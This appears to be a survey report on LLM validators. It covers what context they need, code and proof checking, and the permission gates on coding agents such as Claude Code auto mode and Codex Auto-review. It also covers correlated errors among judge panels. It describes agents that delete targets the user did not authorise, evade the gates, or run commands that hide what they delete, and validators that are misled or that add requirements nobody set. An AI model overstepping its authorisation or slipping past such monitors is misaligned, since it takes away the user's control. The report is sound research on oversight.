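At Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, a validator missed skipped steps because its prompt contained only the request and the reply. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied this problem across seven public datasets in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, changing only the material in the prompt and keeping the model and its instructions the same.

In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them. A validator that was given only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. The same validator flagged the answer when its prompt included the passages, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

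The researchers ran a broader test on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of good items accepted. Guessing scores 50 percent. Three validators scored between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the document and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive of the three, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the document than the cheapest did with the document.

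A validator that can't see the source can be too strict. On summaries of news articles, one validator flagged 93 percent of the wrong sentences but also 80 percent of the correct ones. With the article in its prompt, it flagged 84 percent of the wrong sentences and 31 percent of the correct ones. Judged only by the share of wrong sentences it caught, the validator would have seemed worse with the article.

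Adding a correct summary written by a person pushed the false alarm rate back up to 70 percent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the validator compared the two summaries and flagged anything the human one left out, even if the article supported it. An online retailer should therefore be wary of adding a sample of a good reply to its validator's prompt. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer, where balanced accuracy was 91.9 percent with the reference answer, 85.2 percent with the source material, and 64.5 percent with neither.

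The validator may not need the whole source. When checking answers based on retrieved passages, a validator given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text, found 98 percent of the errors it found with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88. In a separate comparison, false alarms rose from 12.4 per error-free answer with no document to 20.9 with an irrelevant document of similar length.

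Poor verdicts do more damage when the generator acts on them. The researchers had two small models write responses to instructions, and a program checked whether each response met requirements such as a word limit. At first, 84 percent of the requirements passed. After the models revised their responses using complaints from a validator that had seen only the response, 70 percent passed. These revisions fixed 90 failed requirements but broke 331 that had passed. When the models were told to revise without receiving any complaints, 87 percent passed.

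That validator had not seen the user's request, which would be unusual in a real product. In a smaller follow-up, the validator saw the request but not the requirements on form, and the pass rate still fell by 8 points. A retailer could make the same mistake by giving its validator the customer's message but not the company's rules. The evidence for these effects is stronger than the evidence for the researchers' theory about them, since only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set in advance.

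### Newer models on code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found nearly the opposite of agreeableness bias. The study used 114 pairs of short hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair had one correct design and one buggy one, as labeled by simulation. Twelve models each saw a specification and one design at a time, and had to decide, without running the design, whether it was correct.

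| Validator | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5 percent of the buggy designs, but false alarm rates ran from 2 to 59 percent. Some models misapplied Verilog's rules, while others added requirements that were not in the specification or rejected legal features of the language. If GPT-4.1 had the same rates in the 1,000-output example, it would catch 74 of the 75 bad outputs but reject about 544 good ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 would catch 72 bad outputs and reject about 16 good ones.

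Model progress alone does not explain the reversal, because GPT-4.1 was also one of the 14 validators in the student-feedback study, where no model caught more than 53.5 percent of the bad comments. Differences in the task and the prompt must explain much of it. Mahmud's models compared a design with a written specification, while the earlier validators judged advice whose quality depended on a student's intentions. The earlier prompt also attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which may have discouraged the validators from rejecting them.

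Mahmud's standard answer form asked for the verdict first and the reason second. With this form, Gemma 4 called one design correct and then explained, in the same answer, that it was buggy. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 points for three weaker models. Telling these models to trace the circuit's logic step by step helped only when the reason came first. Asking each of three models the same question five times and taking a majority vote did not help, because all five verdicts were the same on 93 to 94 percent of the designs.

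Mahmud also tested the models on artificial bugs from an earlier benchmark, each a single small change to a correct design. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. A developer who tests a validator on planted errors may therefore overestimate how well it catches real ones. Catch rates can also include bad designs that the validator rejected for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 percent of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41 percent of them.

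Jin and Chen reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) that models reviewing ordinary software often reject correct programs. Across their five models, the false alarm rate averaged 41.9 percent when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 60.7 percent when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), Farrag repeated the experiment on the same programs and labels with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The rates were 14.9 and 20.3 percent.

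Farrag then found that many of the labels were wrong. In one of the three benchmarks, the released code defined the tests but never ran them, so any program that loaded counted as correct. Dozens of programs labelled correct had defects, and validators that rejected these programs had often named the defect. With corrected labels, the false alarm rates fell to 3.7 percent for a bare verdict and 5.9 percent for the longer task, while the models missed about 1 percent of the buggy programs.

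These figures may slightly overstate how well the validators perform. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that at least one validator had rejected, so a defective program that all six accepted could still count as correct. The programs were also short and came from public collections that the models may have seen in training. For code of this kind, though, validators now accept correct programs and catch defective ones at nearly the same rate.

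### Current models on mathematical proofs

Proofs are harder to check because they can be long, and a single bad step can invalidate everything after it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on competition-level proofs that experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for a small Qwen model to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

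Different instructions could make a lenient validator harsh. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking led most models to accept almost no flawed proofs, but it also made them reject many correct ones. The prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points. A developer who changes the prompt therefore has to measure both error rates again.

Naik and colleagues also looked at why validators accepted flawed proofs. A validator sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument itself and then passed the proof as if it had contained that argument. One of their prompts makes use of this tendency to fill gaps by asking the validator to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial.

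Judging how serious an error is adds another difficulty. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad, then had two experts and 20 models grade the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with them. The experts' weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76.

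Results on research mathematics come from small samples. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from machine-learning papers withdrawn from a conference. The model flagged 12 of 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw, and 2 of 13 they had described as correct. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a system that checked each step separately caught all 10 invalid proofs but passed only 8 of 11 valid ones.

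A draft can pass repeated checks by even the strongest recent models and still contain an error. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked the draft in 12 independent rounds and found no error. OSVerify, a checking system that Liu helped develop, then found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol and suggested how to fix the three places it affected. This is one case, chosen by a developer of the successful system, so it can't give a catch rate.

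### When checking is easier than producing

Using a model as a validator makes most sense when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as it sometimes is. For example, finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can be very hard, but anyone with a calculator can check a proposed pair by multiplying them, however the pair was found.

To validate a long proof, a model has to search every step for a possible fault, and may have to work out missing steps itself. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difficulty lies in that search. They had the same model, gpt-oss-120b, do two tasks based on research-level problems. It judged whole solutions in one, and whether a specific suspected error was real and serious in the other. They scored each task by how often the model ranked a randomly chosen bad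 case above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on specific errors.

OSVerify uses this difference. One part of the system divides a solution into smaller and smaller pieces and lists anything that might be wrong. A second part examines each suspected error separately and classifies it as imaginary, minor or serious. The first part can flag too many errors because the second filters them.

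Nie and colleagues compared the methods while allowing each to reject at most 5 percent of valid solutions. On the research-level problems, a single verdict from gpt-oss-120b could meet that limit only by accepting every solution. A vote of 16 verdicts caught 35.9 percent of the invalid solutions, and OSVerify caught 58.0 percent. The researchers chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a validator's ability, so these catch rates do not describe the best current models.

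Judging one answer can also be easier than stating in advance what every acceptable answer looks like. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to judge individual programs and also to write tests for the same tasks. The models were fairly good judges, but the tests they wrote accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs, while catching at least 94 percent of wrong ones. A developer who replaces a model validator with tests written by the same model could reject far more correct programs.

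Checking an output stops being easier than generating it when the validator has to redo the generator's work. To judge a comment on a student's program, the validator first has to find the bug, which was also the hardest part of the generator's task. If it makes the same mistake as the generator, the wrong comment will look right. In one study of such feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best generators but still missed nearly half of the bad comments.

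With the retailer's policy and the order record in the prompt, the validator can easily check whether a refund reply deducts the 10 percent restocking fee from €120. Judging whether the reply is "acceptable" is harder, because the validator must first work out which of the retailer's rules apply. The retailer can make the job easier by asking about the fee, the return window and each promise separately, but it still needs a broader check for problems that nobody thought to list.

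## Is a validating model better than the person it replaces?

Coding agents offer the clearest comparison, because a model now often approves the risky actions that a person used to approve. These agents edit files and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. One bad command can erase a database or publish a password. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before changing a file or running most commands. In its auto mode, a validator acts as a gate by deciding whether to allow these actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate called Auto-review.

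### Approval fatigue

A developer working with an agent all day may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93 percent of these prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But people who click "approve" all day tend to stop reading, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

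Users do read some requests. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans may have been harmless and just not what the user wanted, but the user had to read them to know that.

Many users were already bypassing the prompts. As of June 2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover every command that starts a program in a language such as Python, so they allow almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. For such commands, the realistic alternative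 to a validating model was no check.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and copies may exist on both the user's machine and a server shared with colleagues. Claude Code finds branches on the server that look old and prepares a command to delete them.

Auto mode first applies fixed rules, without a model. Actions on an allowlist, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead at once, and so do commands that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the model's check. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because users can review them later through version control.

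Everything else, including the delete command, goes to the validator, which Anthropic calls a classifier. In March this was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long prompt listing more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion or disabling logs, and some exceptions. The model is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If the filter allows the action, it runs; otherwise, the classifier rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the second stage, which is slower and uses more compute, runs only on the few that don't. For the delete command, the second stage should conclude that the request was vague, that the deletion is irreversible,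 and that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier actions, which could include hostile instructions from a web page or file. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

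Kumar and colleagues had found that validators usually do better with more source material, but Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at catching overreach. The agent's own account of events may have influenced the verdict. By August, Anthropic had added back a few selected facts. For example, the classifier now receives the current state of the project's version control before a command that could discard unsaved work.

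When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

### The March figures

Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions by its employees. It measured the share of dangerous actions missed on two other sets, one of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached and one of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

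| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Missed, real overreach | Missed, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage makes the gate far less annoying but somewhat less safe. On 10,000 ordinary actions, it cuts false alarms from 850 to 40, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. Anthropic could have kept the lower miss rate by using the filter alone, but sending users all of its false alarms, about one for every 12 harmless actions, would have brought the fatigue back.

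A miss rate of 17 percent on 52 actions means about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Where an employee had refused, a person had already caught the problem, so the gate could at best match that person.

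In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

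Dangerous actions are rare, so most blocks are probably mistakes even with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the gate would stop about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones. These mistakes do fairly little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement over skipping all checks, but said switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been carefully approving every action.

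### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

By August, Anthropic had directly compared the gate with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

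The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the gate blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the gate allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
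| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these reviewers to the gate, so that a refusal from either stopped the command, would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. But fatigue from the session can't explain why testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early on. Some probably arrived with the habit of approving everything, and others may not have understood what the commands would do.

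In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which has the same title as Anthropic's, the software developer Willison (2026) finds the result believable. He accepts that the gate is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

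### What the test can show about careful experts

The experiment is good evidence about people who click through prompts on work they don't care much about, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who guards a company's live database and gets five prompts a day. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they could reasonably have assumed the study environment was disposable. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them somewhat more careful, but they had no reason to direct that care at the permission prompts.

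The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so an expert who read them would presumably have refused most. The experiment therefore mainly measured whether people were paying attention. It doesn't show how many harmless commands the testers or the gate would have refused under the same conditions.

But expertise doesn't guarantee independence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each analysed data with a coding agent and then recommended whether to continue a policy. For four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The experts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

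Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial doesn't predict whether the same experts would approve deleting a database. It does show that people can do skilled work with an agent and still let it make most of the choices. When asked to justify their decisions, 77 percent repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

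### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

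This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment but has other problems. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they gave the agent. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if the gate prevented nothing. The grader was also a validating model, and its errors could differ between the two groups. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

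### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands but cannot reach the network. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, it asks for permission. With Auto-review, the request goes to a second Codex agent, which considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. In April 2026, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting.

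Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

In a sample of requests from March, Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of those that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false alarm rate was 0.9 percent. But the researchers give reviewer fatigue as a reason for building the gate, and a tired user's approval is an unreliable label. Some of the remaining 0.9 percent may have been requests that the users should have refused.

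OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases of overreach, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. That is close to auto mode's 89 percent on planted commands, but the cases were different and nobody tested human reviewers on OpenAI's. Synthetic cases can also be easier than real ones. Anthropic's gate missed 5.7 percent of synthetic data leaks and 17 percent of real overreach, though the two sets also involved different kinds of danger.

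Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". In their tests, people and automated attackers misled it into approving commands. It also never examines what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't stop Codex from damaging a file Codex already has permission to edit.

### When the request is ambiguous

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's general aim was clear but the exact targets were not. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches or stored files, or restart services. The wording ranged from explicit commands to hints such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each simulated environment contained both the targets the user had authorised and similar ones that belonged to someone else or had to stay untouched.

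Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected targets outside the user's authority. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0 percent) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions (19.8 percent).

Part of the failure came from actions the gate never examined. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8 percent) were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The simulated systems kept their records in such files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes opened the list of jobs and deleted an entry. It was using the tool available, not trying to evade the gate. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unsafe, and all of those went through.

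The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did examine. It missed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70.3 percent) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9 percent). It tended to block commands that deleted many things at once, but rarely blocked a precise command aimed at a colleague's branch. To catch the precise command, it would have needed to know who owned the branch, and its prompt leaves out the search results that might have shown this.

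The gate therefore made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent completed 29.7 percent of the tasks safely without it and 32.8 percent with it. Most of the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the share rose from 43.8 to 59.4 percent. The share fell slightly for tasks that involved deleting stored files.

Another language model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, using a list of authorised targets for each task. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would only lower the overall miss rate to 79.6 percent, so labelling errors of this kind are unlikely to explain the result.

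### Why the figures differ so much

Auto mode's catch rate was 89 percent in one test and 19 percent in another. Both can be right.

| Test | Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreach | Auto mode | 83% | 0.4%, on separate ordinary actions |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Auto mode | 89% | Not reported |
| The same commands | Paid testers | 13.6% | Not reported |
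| Synthetic overreach | Auto-review | 90.3% | 0.9%, on requests users had approved |
| Ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier examined | Auto mode | 29.7% | 31.9% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | Auto mode | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The choice of test cases explains most of the gap. A classifier can recognise from the text that a command to wipe a disk is dangerous, whoever asked for it, but cancelling job 4819 is dangerous only if the user meant job 4812. Anthropic found the same weakness when it analysed its classifier's misses. The classifier had often identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Ji and colleagues filled a benchmark with cases like the job cancellation, and they say that their miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent.

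It is less clear how often such cases arise in practice. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes vague instructions as common in work on live computer systems and finds that agents following them regularly overstep the user's intended limits. But the stress test deliberately concentrated on those situations, so 81 percent isn't an estimate of what auto mode misses in ordinary work.

Actions that never reached the classifier account for a smaller part of the misses. Leaving them out raises the catch rate on ambiguous tasks only from 19.0 to 29.7 percent. This gap in coverage may matter less in an ordinary software project, where version control can undo a bad edit, than in one whose files directly control running services. Auto-review has a similar gap because it reviews only requests to act outside its sandbox. The 90.3 percent figure applies to requests that reach the reviewer, and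 in OpenAI's example 9,280 of 10,000 actions did not.

The gate's 81 percent miss rate on ambiguous tasks can't be compared directly with the testers' 86.4 percent, because the testers faced obvious dangers and nobody has given people the ambiguous tasks. A user who knows which jobs are theirs might do far better than the classifier if they read the prompt, though after 50 earlier prompts they might not read it.

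### Commands that hide what they do

Sometimes even a careful reader can't judge a command from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it removes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

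An October 2026 test of auto mode used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the tasks with auto mode and 71.6 percent when a similar agent ran with no approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8 and 19.7 percent. These results are evidence about auto mode's design more than about Anthropic's product, because the classifier ran on an OpenAI model and the agent on a Chinese one. The runs without approval also used different agent software.

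Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, and kept the same models. Caper saves a copy of an isolated environment's state, runs each command there, and gives a validating model a short report of what changed. If the model objects, Caper restores the saved copy. Harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8 to 10.0 percent on the broader set. In matching tasks with a harmless tool, Caper wrongly blocked the command 2 percent of the time.

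A person who sees only the text of a command lacks the same information as the classifier. A careful engineer might open the project's files and find the harmful line, but that takes minutes, and some of the tools in this test were compiled programs that people can't easily read. A model given a report of the command's effects could decide in about three seconds. On such commands, a validator with that report may do better than even a careful person who relies on the prompt alone, though nobody has tested the two side by side.

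### Scarce attention

The August experiment is the best evidence so far that a validating model can do this job better than the people who were doing it. It supports the efficacy explanation, but the people did badly largely because careful attention is scarce. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take an engineer six hours. With Auto-review, only three requests reached the user, and reviewing them at the same pace would take a minute and a half.

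A gate can therefore improve human review by giving the reviewer fewer cases to check. But the reviewer then sees only the cases that the gate sends them. The nine or so real overreaching actions that auto mode missed in March would have run without a prompt, and a careful engineer might have stopped some of them.

Anthropic now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, but it still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its current product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. It also describes a fixed rule that prevents auto mode from approving by itself any command it recognises as deleting critical folders, regardless of the classifier's output.

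## Do more validators, or different ones, make up for one validator's mistakes?

The online retailer's validator catches 80 percent of wrong drafts and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. The retailer could run several validators on every draft and follow the majority, hoping the others would outvote a validator that made a mistake. This works well only if the validators tend to make mistakes on different drafts.

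### What independent votes would achieve

In 1785 the mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote, such as a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows, because the votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted toward the right answer.

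If the retailer had several validators as good as its present one, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote on the same 1,000 drafts would give these results:

| Validators | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Wrong drafts missed (of 50) | Correct drafts rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10 | 95 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 2.8% | 5 | 27 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.9% | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

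A majority vote raises the catch rate only if each validator catches more than half of the wrong drafts. The validators that checked comments on students' programs typically caught less than 25 percent of the bad comments. Nine independent validators that each catch 25 percent would catch only 5 percent by majority vote, even if each is right about most outputs. So in that study, rejecting a comment when any four of the 14 validators objected caught more bad comments than a majority vote did.

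Voters who never communicate may still not be independent, because a common influence, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking, can lead them to make the same mistakes. If the order record wrongly lists the headphones as unopened, nine validators that read it will probably all approve the €120 refund. When the evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely.

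### A panel of nine models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a real panel falls short of independence. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and took the majority label of 100 people as the right answer.

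On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A correlation of 0 would mean that one judge's errors give no clue to another's, and 1 would mean that both judges err on exactly the same items. Kohli converted this figure into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

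Averaging independent votes cancels out much of their error, but correlated errors cancel less. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as steady as the panel's. For these nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.391, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.95. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

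Kohli also used a simulation to estimate how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. It drew the nine votes separately but kept each judge's pattern of mistakes at three levels of difficulty, defined by how much people disagreed. Kohli repeated the analysis on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Expected with independent errors |
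|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was right 90.9 percent of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1 percent of the items where the judges disagreed. A developer could reasonably send those cases to a person, but about one in 11 of the unanimous verdicts would still be wrong.

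Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of the dataset that people disagreed on most. But ambiguity can't account for the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes barely helped. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. A standard method that estimates the judges' error rates without any labels lowered it to 70.7 percent. One method that used the correlations between judges beat a simple majority vote on RewardBench but did worse on AlphaNLI.

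### Why models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, and Kohli's panel is one example. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33 percent of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

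Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, often an attractive one. A majority vote of its 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick the right answer.

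On the larger leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and a shared architecture (the design of the network) added about 8 points. Even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture, more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers. This is a problem for any validator that solves the task itself and compares results, because it will pass a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. When the researchers used one model's answers as the marking key, less accurate models got scores that were too high, especially if they came from the same company as that model.

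Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on at least 80 percent of questions, so raw agreement makes any pair of good models look alike. The researchers' measure corrects for this much as Cohen's kappa does, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

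Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, so simply choosing a different model as the judge doesn't remove this bias.

Neither study establishes why the mistakes converge. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend and that it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They also found that a different architecture might not be enough to prevent it. Similar training data is a plausible cause, but testing this would require making a model less like the others without making it worse.

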